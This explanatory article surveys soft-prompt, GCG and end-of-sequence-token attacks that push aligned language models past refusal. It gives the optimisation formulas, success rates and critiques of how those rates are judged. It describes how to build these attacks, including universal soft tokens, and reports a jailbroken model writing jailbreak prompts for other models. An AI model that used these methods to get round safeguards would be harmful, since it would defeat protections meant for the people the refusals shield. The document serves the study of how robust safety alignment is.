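# Soft-prompt and added-token attacks on refusal in aligned language models

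## How prompts become vectors and what a refusal is

Soft-prompt and added-token attacks are ways to get an aligned language model to answer requests it would ordinarily refuse. Developers align a model by training it further, after the main training on large amounts of text, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The attacks add something to a request or disturb it slightly, using vectors found by optimisation, special tokens or random noise. Some researchers study them to measure how easily a safeguard breaks. Others use them to probe what a model can already do, since a model that gives a detailed and correct answer after a small change to the input could presumably have produced that answer all along.

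The word "presumably" is needed because the answer may be worthless or a chance success among hundreds of samples, and the added vectors may themselves have supplied information to the model.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model computes with numbers, so text must first be converted to numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up in a table each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. If every embedding has $e$ numbers, a request of $n$ tokens becomes a grid with $n$ rows and $e$ columns, and all later computation runs on this grid.

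At the end of that computation the model gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

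Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), $y_t$ for the reply's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) describes each token as a further condition that refines the probabilities of what follows. This applies to the reply as well as the request, so an apology at the start of a reply affects the probabilities of every token after it.

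Any list of $e$ numbers can serve as a row of the grid, even if it isn't in the table. A token from the vocabulary is called a hard token, while a soft token is an input vector found by optimisation that need not match any vocabulary entry.

### How training makes refusals likely

Developers teach refusal mostly by two kinds of training, and Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write out the quantity that each one minimises. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data pair a harmful request $x$ with a refusal $r$, and training raises the probability of each refusal token in turn:

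$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_{t+1}\mid x,\,r_{\le t})$$

Preference training uses a refusal $r$ and a harmful reply $h$ to the same request. In one common version, direct preference optimisation, the loss for such a pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

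where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful reply. Both losses reward a shift in probabilities, and neither has a term for deleting knowledge. Training is free to achieve the shift in whatever way comes easiest.

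Refusals often begin with stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 (2023), and 96.1% of the replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

### A thin layer or a changed capability

The thin-layer hypothesis, as it might be called, is that alignment training changes which kind of reply the model starts but leaves its abilities intact. If so, a modest change to the input should bring back competent answers, with details that the attacker did not supply. The changed-capability hypothesis is that training has altered what the model can do, so even a model pushed into complying would give vague or wrong answers. Which hypothesis is right could depend on the model and the topic. A vague answer doesn't prove the changed-capability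 hypothesis, because the model may never have had the ability.

The thin-layer view has an older and more general relative, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, quote that claim and also give the critics' case: on many tasks performance goes on improving through long fine-tuning, which is odd if everything was already there. Their remedy is to make the claim measurable. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model $\theta$, they define

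$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target when it has access to the model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that pretrained models make many hard tasks achievable with short programs. Their experiments in mathematics, translation and instruction following support it. They did not test refusal.

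Qi and colleagues provide the main evidence that safety training is a thin layer, mostly affecting the first few tokens of a reply. An unaligned Llama 2, with no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of their instructions. When they started its reply with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also compared the probabilities that aligned and unaligned models gave each token in harmful answers, and found that these differed mostly at the first few positions. When they started an aligned model's reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, its rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. This last result is slightly weaker evidence because the supplied opening contains some of the harmful content, and the judge (GPT-4) rated whether the output was harmful, not whether it was correct.

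Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's concentration on a reply's first few tokens to the data. People rarely write examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. Lyu and colleagues add that, in supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. An unaligned model that has seen "I cannot" can already continue the refusal with some confidence, so they argue that the later tokens contribute little to learning. Their theorem assumes that $p$ is close to 1 after the opening, but they measured about 0.5, where the gradient is still half its maximum. Their argument therefore explains why training favours early tokens better than it explains a sharp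 cut-off after them.

The depth of refusal also depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, a staged training order suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, mean suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. So shallow refusal is more a result of common training methods than an inevitable property of aligned models. But the result leaves open whether deeper suppression removes the underlying ability to produce unsafe replies.

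A task with a checkable result is a better test of ability. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of one code-writing model to rewrite safe programs to contain a specified security flaw, then checked the flagged output with analysis tools and by hand. They ran each model before and after an edit that removes refusal from its parameters. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, refused every request before the edit and succeeded in 88–97% of attempts afterwards. The smallest, with 3 billion, had rarely refused, and after the edit it succeeded in only 25–48% of attempts. For the large model on this task, refusal was hiding a latent capability, which here means something a model can do under some input or intervention but does not do under ordinary prompting. Counting only refusals would have made the small model seem the more dangerous of the two,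 even though it often failed at the task.

### Soft prompts and who can use them

A soft prompt is a sequence of one or more soft tokens placed in a model's input. The technique began as a way to save money. Fine-tuning, then the standard way to adapt a model to a task, adjusts every parameter and leaves the operator with a separate full-sized copy of the model for each task (Lester and Constant, 2022, *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*). Written instructions avoided the copies but performed much worse at the time.

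Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, sits between the two. The request enters as its usual grid of embeddings, $X_e$, with $n$ rows. The soft prompt is a second grid $P_e$ with $p$ rows of the same width, and the model receives the two stacked together, $[P_e;X_e]$. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Fill $P_e$ with starting values, either random numbers or the embeddings of real words.
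2. Run the model on $[P_e;X_e]$ and measure how improbable it finds the desired output $Y$.
3. Compute how a small change in each input number would alter that measure, adjust $P_e$ accordingly, and leave all of the model's own parameters frozen.
4. Repeat over many examples.

The largest model tested had 11 billion parameters, and a five-token soft prompt for it has 20,480 adjustable numbers. With the default of 100 soft tokens, prompt tuning of that model matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Even a single soft token gave strong results with that model. Smaller models needed longer prompts and still lagged behind.

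The resulting vectors are hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues found that the vocabulary words nearest to a learned vector often formed sensible clusters, but the prompt made little sense as a sequence. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a small personal project, the words nearest to a prompt trained for brevity were unrelated fragments in four languages.

An attacker replaces the useful training goal with a harmful one, typically by optimising the vectors until the model begins a compliant reply. Finding the vectors requires access to the model's parameters, because step 3 runs backwards through the whole network, and using them requires a way to write numbers directly into the input. An ordinary chat window or text interface offers neither, since its tokenizer produces only hard tokens. Nordby considers this a safety advantage and proposes soft prompts as a tool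 for laboratories and the outside evaluators they give access to. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, start from the same fact but are more worried, because anyone can download an open-weight model and change its internal numbers. The two positions are compatible because they concern different models, and a developer who publishes a model's parameters gives up the safety advantage Nordby describes.

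### What five tokens can hold

Soft tokens are much more flexible than words, and a worked example shows by how much. Take a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Five hard tokens allow $32{,}000^5$ combinations, and

$$5\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 75\ \text{bits}$$

so 75 yes-or-no choices are enough to single out any one of them. Five soft tokens consist of $5\times4{,}096=20{,}480$ numbers, each of which the optimiser can move up or down by small amounts. If the computer stores every number in 16 bits, the five vectors occupy 327,680 bits. That figure is a ceiling, since the model will react identically to many tiny differences, but it is thousands of times the capacity of five words.

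The gap matters when inferring a latent capability from a successful attack. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of just 4,358 bits to bring a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2% on school mathematics problems, when none of their pretrained models had scored above 29.6% unaided. Five soft tokens, unlike five words, can hold far more than that, so a soft prompt optimised on examples of a task could be supplying part of the ability to do it. But 4,358 bits is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the ability must have come from the model. How much an attack contributes depends on what the attacker optimises for. Vectors optimised to produce a short compliant opening with no harmful content are unlikely to encode an answer.

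### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the model as having complied. With $n$ requests and up to $K$ replies to each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give its common form as

$$\text{ASR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\text{some reply } y_{it},\ t\le K,\ \text{has}\ J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big]$$

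where $q_i$ is the $i$-th request and $J$ is the judge's verdict. Everything depends on $J$ and $K$.

The cheapest judge is a list of refusal phrases: a reply that contains none of them counts as a success. As Schwinn and colleagues note, this goes wrong in both directions, because nonsense contains no apology and a harmful answer may include one. Other judges are models that read the reply. One kind is a classifier trained on human preferences. Another is a language model that follows the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring scheme, and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) a reply is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

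$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

with $r=1$ for a refusal and $r=0$ otherwise, and a reply counts as a success above 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues applied all three to 50 requests. The first two rows below are averages over three models, and the last two are for Llama 2 with no attack.

| What the model received | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request translated into little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
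| Request wrapped in a science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Unchanged request, one reply | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged request, any of 100 replies | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Of 50 replies that one model gave to translated requests, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they were neither refusals nor useful answers.

Better judges help only up to a point. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four judge models against 6,642 human-labelled replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right barely more often than chance. The sample was hard because it included only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The labellers also marked compliant replies as harmful even if the instructions in them would not work, so agreement with the labels would not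 show that a model could give instructions that work. Judges can also distort comparisons when they make different mistakes on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems with the same true success rate score 0.60 and 0.46.

The number of attempts can affect the measured success rate as much as the judge does. If each reply independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ replies is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p=0.01$, this chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will flag at least one in a set of 100 about 63% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues measured a 68.5% success rate for an attack on Llama 2 when they counted only the first reply that began as intended, and 100% when any reply during the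 optimisation could count.

In the last row of the table, a hundred ordinary draws, with nothing added to the request, produced replies that the strictest judge accepted for half of the requests. An informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that alignment makes harmful replies rare without ruling them out, which would fit the idea that alignment is a thin layer. Because ordinary sampling can succeed this often, an attack that runs for hundreds of steps and counts a success at any of them should be compared with the same model given the same number of tries and no attack.

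## Learned vectors appended to harmful requests

The best-known embedding attack adds a few soft tokens after an unchanged harmful request. Schwinn and colleagues built it for open-weight models in 2024 and reported that it broke every model they tested. This result appears to strongly support the thin-layer hypothesis. It is good evidence that the content of the replies comes from the model, but much weaker evidence that the replies are correct. Later experiments with stricter counting found far fewer harmful answers than the original numbers suggest.

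### What the attack optimises

Let $e$ be the embeddings of the request, $a$ the soft tokens after it, and $y$ the affirmative target, a sentence of $m$ tokens that agrees to help and repeats the wording of the request. The attack looks for the $a$ that makes this sentence most probable, by minimising the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal L(e,a,y)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid [e;a],\,y_{<j})$$

which adds up how improbable the model finds each token of the target. Suppose the target has 15 tokens. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 34.5. If it gives each of them 0.9, the loss is about 1.6, and the model will produce the whole opening about one time in five under random sampling, or every time if the software always picks the most probable token.

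This loss has the same form as the one developers minimise when they teach a model to refuse, with an agreeable opening in place of the apology. But developers adjust the model's parameters $\theta$, whereas the attacker freezes $\theta$ and adjusts only $a$. Each step of the attack computes the gradient of the loss, which has one entry for every number in the soft tokens, and applies the update

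$$a^{t+1}=a^{t}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_a\mathcal L(e,a^{t},y)\big)$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into $+1$ or $-1$, so every number in every soft token moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Schwinn and colleagues compared this rule with plain gradient descent, a version that rescales the gradient and a version with momentum, and found the signed rule the most stable. A likely reason is that gradients can be far larger for some numbers than for others, and a fixed step stops a few numbers from dominating the update. The team set no limit on how far the vectors could move, because they were interested in the worst case.

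### One request or many

An individual attack optimises separate soft tokens for each request, so request $i$ gets its own $a_i$:

$$\min_{a_i}\ \mathcal L(e_i,a_i,y_i)$$

A universal attack looks for a single set of soft tokens that works across all $N$ requests at once:

$$\min_{a}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(e_i,a,y_i)$$

An attacker can reuse a universal set on new requests without further optimisation. It is useful to researchers mainly because they can test it on requests that weren't used in the optimisation, which gives direct evidence about latent capability. Soft tokens tuned to a single request can hold many thousands of bits, some of which could in principle be specific to the answer. A set tuned to one half of a collection can't contain the answers to the other half, so whatever the model writes for those requests must come from its own parameters and the request.

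### How often it succeeded

For the published version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and judged the responses with HarmBench's own classifier. Individual attacks succeeded 100% of the time on every model compared: Llama 2, Vicuna (an early open chat model), Mistral, and versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with an additional defence. A separate run on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also reached 100%. On average, the optimiser needed only nine steps to get an affirmative response.

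These rates are cumulative. The researchers checked the model's reply 20 times during each optimisation and counted a request as broken if any of the 20 replies was harmful. According to the paper's appendix, the evaluation also generated 100 tokens "following the instruction, adversarial embedding, and target". If this means that the software wrote the agreeable opening into the reply instead of waiting for the model to produce it, the opening alone may explain some of the successes. Qi and colleagues had got harmful output from aligned models more than half the time just by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer. A run with the opening and no soft tokens would separate the two effects.

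The 100% on Mistral is also weak evidence about refusal, because the appendix lists the pretrained model, not a chat version, and even the chat version refuses very little. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) found that the chat version complied with 99% of harmful requests without any attack. Llama 2 is a much more informative case because it refuses almost all such requests.

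For the universal attack, Schwinn and colleagues optimised the soft tokens on half of the HarmBench requests and tested them on the other half. Llama 2 complied with 91.6% of the test requests. They compared this with fine-tuning, the usual way to remove a model's safety training. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful conversations produced a compliance rate of 88.8%, which the universal attack matched after 9 steps and exceeded after 20.

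The difference between 91.6% for the soft tokens and 88.8% for fine-tuning is too small to mean much. The soft tokens also had an advantage because they were optimised on requests from the same collection as the test, while the fine-tuning data came from elsewhere. An earlier preprint by Schwinn and colleagues reported 93.6% for the universal attack on a different set of requests, but the same 88.8% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is unlikely to score identically on two different tests, so one of the comparisons may not be like for like. The efficiency result is more reliable. The attack needed fewer steps and less memory than fine-tuning, and no examples of harmful answers.

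### Why extra soft tokens can make the attack worse

The preprint by Schwinn and colleagues reports results for three soft-prompt lengths. A longer prompt sometimes did worse than a shorter one, even though it gives the optimiser more numbers to work with. In the rows below, the attack was optimised and tested on the same requests. "Any check" means that one success during the optimisation was enough, and "final vectors" means that only the soft tokens from the last step counted.

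| Success rate | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, individual, any check | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Llama 2, universal, final vectors | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Vicuna, universal, any check | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Vicuna, universal, final vectors | 85.4% | 87.1% | 71.2% |

Llama 2 is the more resistant of the two models, and a single vector often fails to lower the loss enough. Extra vectors give the optimiser more ways to lower it. On Vicuna, one vector is nearly always enough at some point in the run. After that, further optimisation keeps raising the probability of an opening that was already likely, and the loss doesn't measure the rest of the reply. The vectors can then drift to values that make the opening likely but the rest of the reply worse, and adding vectors gives them more ways to do this.

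Schwinn and colleagues call this overfitting. They did not test the explanation on Vicuna, but several of their observations fit it. Vicuna's rate under "any check" stays near 98% at every length, so the longer runs did find good vectors, but the optimiser then moved past them. When they tested universal attacks on new requests, vectors from the final step also generally did worse than those from earlier steps. In that test, the benefit of length disappears even on Llama 2. With half of the requests used for optimisation and half for testing, the final vectors scored 90.8% with one soft token, 67.3% with five and 79.6% with twenty.

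The preprint counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, so gibberish also counted. The fall in success rate from 87.1% to 71.2% on Vicuna therefore can't be due to garbled text. It probably means that the model more often agreed to help and then apologised or declined later in the reply.

### Searching over real tokens instead

Before soft tokens, the standard optimisation attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It also adds a suffix to the request to make the model begin its reply affirmatively, but the suffix must consist of hard tokens, so the result is ordinary, if nonsensical, text.

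This restriction makes the optimisation much harder, because there is no such thing as moving a small distance from one word to the next. GCG uses the gradient as a rough guide. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss at position $k$ of the suffix, then replacing the current token $u$ with token $v$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx(E_v-E_u)\cdot g_k$$

where $E_u$ and $E_v$ are the two tokens' embeddings. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), describe the procedure that follows from this:

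1. Start with a suffix of fixed length.
2. Use the gradient to pick promising replacements, and build a batch of candidate suffixes from them.
3. Run the model on every candidate and measure the actual loss.
4. Keep the best candidate and repeat.

Step 3 takes most of GCG's time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20, there are 640,000 possible single replacements in each iteration. The formula above is only accurate for small movements, and two tokens' embeddings may lie far apart, so GCG has to test many candidates to find one that helps, and then it changes only one token. In one iteration, the soft-token attack runs the model forwards and backwards once and changes every number in every vector. Schwinn and colleagues found it orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks they compared it with, including GCG. In the experiments of Dubey and colleagues, an improved version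 of GCG took about 730 seconds per request on a data-centre GPU and broke 75% of requests.

Anyone can paste a GCG suffix into a chat window, whereas soft tokens require write access to the model's input vectors. Rounding each soft token to the nearest vocabulary token doesn't solve this, because Schwinn and colleagues found that the attack then stops working. Zou and colleagues also reported that suffixes optimised on open-weight models worked on other models, including closed ones, which would mean an attacker never needs the target's parameters.

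The claim that these suffixes transfer between models has not held up well. Meade and colleagues tested suffixes on 13 open-weight models and measured how much each raised the rate of harmful replies. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna and similar models worked on some models whose only safety training was supervised fine-tuning. On all six models with preference training, the average rise was close to zero. Suffixes optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not transfer to the 13-billion-parameter version. Optimising directly on that larger model, for up to 24 hours per suffix, raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of 4 percentage points.

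By comparison, universal soft tokens achieved 91.6% on unseen requests to the smaller Llama 2, a striking difference even allowing for different judges and counting methods. This result shows that many inputs produce compliance and that they are easy to find when the search isn't limited to real words. Someone who had tested the Llama 2 family only with GCG might have concluded instead that preference training had made the models robust or had changed what they could do.

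Soft tokens may also help attack closed models indirectly. Schwinn and colleagues applied a universal attack to Llama 2 and asked it to write text prompts that would jailbreak another model. They collected 200 attempts for each request, and these gave a success rate of 43.6%. Without the soft tokens, Llama 2 generally declined to write such prompts.

### Newer models and stricter counting

Two groups re-ran the soft-token attack on newer models in 2026. Both used it as a baseline for attacks they were proposing, so they had little reason to tune it for the best result.

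In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) evaluated one final reply per request and counted it as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 classified it as harmful. They also recorded how many replies contained no refusal phrase. The rates below are for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Soft tokens, no refusal phrase | Soft tokens, judged harmful | GCG, judged harmful |
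|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 69.8% | 46.2% | 29.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 40.6% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 18.9% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 82.7% | 18.1% | 23.5% |

On HarmBench, the same attack on Llama 2 produced harmful answers to 39.4% of requests, while Schwinn and colleagues reported 100% for the same model and a similar set of requests. Most of the gap could come from counting a success in any of 20 replies instead of in one. If every request had a 39% chance of success at each of 20 independent checks, more than 99.9% of requests would succeed at least once. This calculation overstates the effect, because checks within one optimisation run are not independent and some requests are harder than others. The supplied opening, if there was one, could account for some of the remaining gap.

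The most unusual result was for Llama 3.2, where the soft tokens removed refusal phrases from more than four-fifths of replies but fewer than one in five replies was harmful. Li and colleagues read cases from all the attacks they tested in which the phrase list and the judges disagreed, and found four recurring patterns. Some replies repeated the same few characters to the end. Some refused in Chinese, which an English phrase list misses. Some turned the request into a film script or a story. Others kept the form of an answer but changed the subject, such as one that opened as instructions for a bomb and then listed flour, water, salt and baking soda. Across all models and both collections, about a third of the replies to the soft-token attack had no refusal phrase, yet both judges rated them harmless. About 15% were harmful but counted as refusals, typically because they included a warning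 that the activity was illegal.

Dubey and colleagues drew 20 replies to each of 100 requests, both with and without the attack, to show what the soft tokens add beyond repeated sampling. With the attack, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 8% to 58% on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from 16% to 75% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and from 13% to 95% on a small version of Qwen2.5. On Mistral, it fell from 99% to 70%. That model had almost no refusal for the attack to remove, and the most likely explanation for the fall is that the vectors damaged replies that would otherwise have complied.

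All the models in these two studies have 9 billion parameters or fewer. The results also cover only soft tokens added after the request, and other embedding attacks may do better. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which compares several training defences, reports that attacks on the prompt's own vectors "essentially always succeed against all methods" unless the attacker is restricted. The defences showed different results only when the attacker could control just a small fraction of the numbers in each vector.

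### Are the answers any good?

The argument that the capability is already latent in the model rests on the affirmative target, which agrees to help and restates the request but adds no step, ingredient or fact. When a model goes on to write a page of detailed instructions, the details therefore come from the model. The universal results strengthen the argument, because the soft tokens also worked on requests that were not used in the optimisation. It is therefore very unlikely that the vectors supply the content.

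Content that comes from the model can still be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether optimising for an affirmative response leads the model to make more things up. They measured two other properties of the replies, perplexity and toxicity. Perplexity is low when a language model can predict a text well. It was lower under attack for all the models they tested, which they took as a sign that the text was still of good quality, but endless repetition also has low perplexity. The toxicity score, from a classifier trained on offensive language, rose significantly for Llama 2 and Mistral but not for Vicuna. This score has little to do with competence, since a technically competent answer could be polite. One of the three sample replies in their appendix is entirely about a different crime from the one in the request.

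Checking the answers directly would require experts, and for the most dangerous topics it would be hard to do safely. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way round this. They made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics, then attacked those models and marked the results. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of the original model and $A_1$ the accuracy of the attacked model on the questions it does answer, the tax is the share of accuracy lost:

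$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}$$

The tax, meaning the share of accuracy lost, varied widely between attacks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally solves 93.9% of the school problems. After an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, the tax was as high as 91%, leaving an accuracy of about 8%. Attacks that fine-tuned the model or filled the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little. Because some attacks restored nearly full accuracy, the refusal training could not have removed the ability, so the other attacks must have caused the losses. How often an attack got past refusal did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. GCG and one of the rewriting attacks succeeded about equally often on the school problems, but the rewriting attack reduced accuracy far more and was among the most damaging of all the attacks.

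GCG is the closest relative of the soft-token attack in this experiment because it has the same target and leaves the request intact. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence on GCG from Anthropic. It tested 28 attacks on Claude models with biology questions and found that GCG suffixes barely reduced accuracy on any model, from the weakest to the strongest. However, the questions were harmless and the suffixes came from a stored collection, so the models were not refusing to begin with. These results show that a nonsense string after a question doesn't stop a model from answering it properly, but they don't establish that a suffix that defeats refusal has equally little effect on accuracy, although the results of Nikolić and colleagues point that way.

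It is unclear whether the same is true of soft tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks which add more tokens tend to reduce accuracy more, and soft-token attacks add only a few. But hard tokens all appeared in the model's training data, even if in more ordinary contexts, whereas a soft token can lie anywhere in the embedding space, and the results on Mistral and Llama 3.2 suggest that a badly placed one can spoil a reply. The direct test would be to take a model trained to refuse mathematics, attack it with soft tokens optimised only for an agreeable opening, and mark its answers. Schwinn and colleagues ran a similar test in a separate experiment, attacking a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books and checking its answers against the facts. The attack recovered many correct answers, but the questions asked only for simple facts, such as a character's name, which are easier to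 get right than a long procedure.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is incapable of giving harmful answers. Soft tokens reached only 18% on Llama 3.2, but a different embedding attack, proposed by Li and colleagues, drew harmful answers from the same model to 75.6% of the same requests under the same two judges. The model could evidently produce such answers to most of the requests despite its size, but the soft tokens failed to elicit them.

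## Special tokens added without optimisation

An end-of-sequence token is a hard token that marks the end of a text in training data, and a model normally produces it to finish a reply. An attacker can add it to a prompt without the write access to input vectors that soft tokens require or the long search over real tokens that GCG requires. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) appended up to 19 copies of it to harmful requests and found that some aligned models then complied. *Mind the Inconspicuous* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, extends the tests from 12 open-weight models to 16. The figures below come from the 2024 version.

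This attack rarely works on most models, but when it does, it is unusually clear evidence of latent capability, because the added tokens carry almost no information. The attacker chooses only how many copies to add, and a choice among 19 numbers carries $\log_2 19\approx4.2$ bits, whereas five soft tokens can hold up to 327,680 bits. Any detail in the answer must therefore come from the model and the request.

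### Results on 12 models

Yu and colleagues used 128 requests from AdvBench and counted a reply as a success only if it contained no refusal phrase and ChatGPT judged it harmful. Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, Qwen is Alibaba's, Tulu comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and MPT comes from MosaicML.

| Model | Request alone | With 1 to 19 end-of-sequence tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5, 7 billion parameters | 0% | 71.1% |
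| Tulu 2, 7 billion | 0.8% | 68.8% |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion | 0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 19.5% | 28.1% |
| MPT, 7 billion | 5.5% | 15.6% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0% | 9.4% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 7 billion | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0% | 0.8% |

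The rate rose by less than 11 percentage points on nine of the 12 models. The larger increases were on Vicuna 1.5 and the two Tulu models, while the rate barely changed on Vicuna's previous version. That older version isn't robust in general, since GCG alone broke it so often that there was little room for improvement. Resistance to end-of-sequence tokens is apparently a poor guide to how a model will fare against other attacks.

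Vicuna is also a weak test of safety training. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classes it among the models without explicit safety training, so it presumably learned to refuse from the conversations in its training data. The Llama models, which did have such training, mostly kept refusing.

### Nineteen tries against one

For each request, Yu and colleagues tried every number of added tokens from 1 to 19 and counted a success if any of these worked. They tried the unmodified request only once. They ran the models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, so repeating the same request would have produced the same reply.

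This makes the headline figures hard to interpret. If each number of tokens worked independently on 6.3% of requests, then 71% of requests would succeed at least once in 19 tries:

$$1-(1-0.063)^{19}\approx0.71$$

The tries are surely not independent, so the true rate for a fixed number of tokens is probably higher than 6.3%, but it could still be far below 71%. With ten end-of-sequence tokens and GCG's starting suffix, before any optimisation, the smaller Tulu model complied with somewhat more than 10% of requests, compared with 68.8% in the table. This is only a rough guide to the rate for a fixed number of tokens, because the table's condition did not include the suffix.

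A fairer baseline would give the model 19 slightly different versions of each request. Vega and colleagues ran a similar test with 25 randomly changed versions of each request and deterministic replies. Success rates rose by up to about 20 points on models with safety training and on models without it, such as Vicuna 1.5. They used other requests, another judge and a stricter rule for combining the 25 replies. Still, random typing errors seem able to produce rises as large as those on nine of the 12 models, though apparently not the rise on Vicuna 1.5. Inserting a random string, which is closer to what Yu and colleagues did, raised success rates less than changing characters inside the request.

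The judge's false alarms also add up over 19 tries. In a check against 200 hand-labelled replies, the combined judge flagged 6% of the safe ones. The problem must be smaller than that rate suggests, because the judge flagged replies to only one of 128 requests on the larger Llama 2, out of more than 2,400 replies in total. It evidently doesn't flag plain refusals, although it might flag odd replies that neither refuse nor help.

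The better evidence for an effect comes from Yu and colleagues, who ran existing attacks with and without ten end-of-sequence tokens added to each request, using the same budget both times. With GCG, limited to 500 steps, the tokens raised the success rate on both Llama 2 models by more than 30 points. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to rewrite jailbreak templates and was limited to 100 queries per request. Its success rate rose by more than 20 points on the smaller Llama 2 and by about 30 on the larger Gemma. The tokens therefore help other attacks on Llama 2 as well, even though they seldom defeat its refusal on their own.

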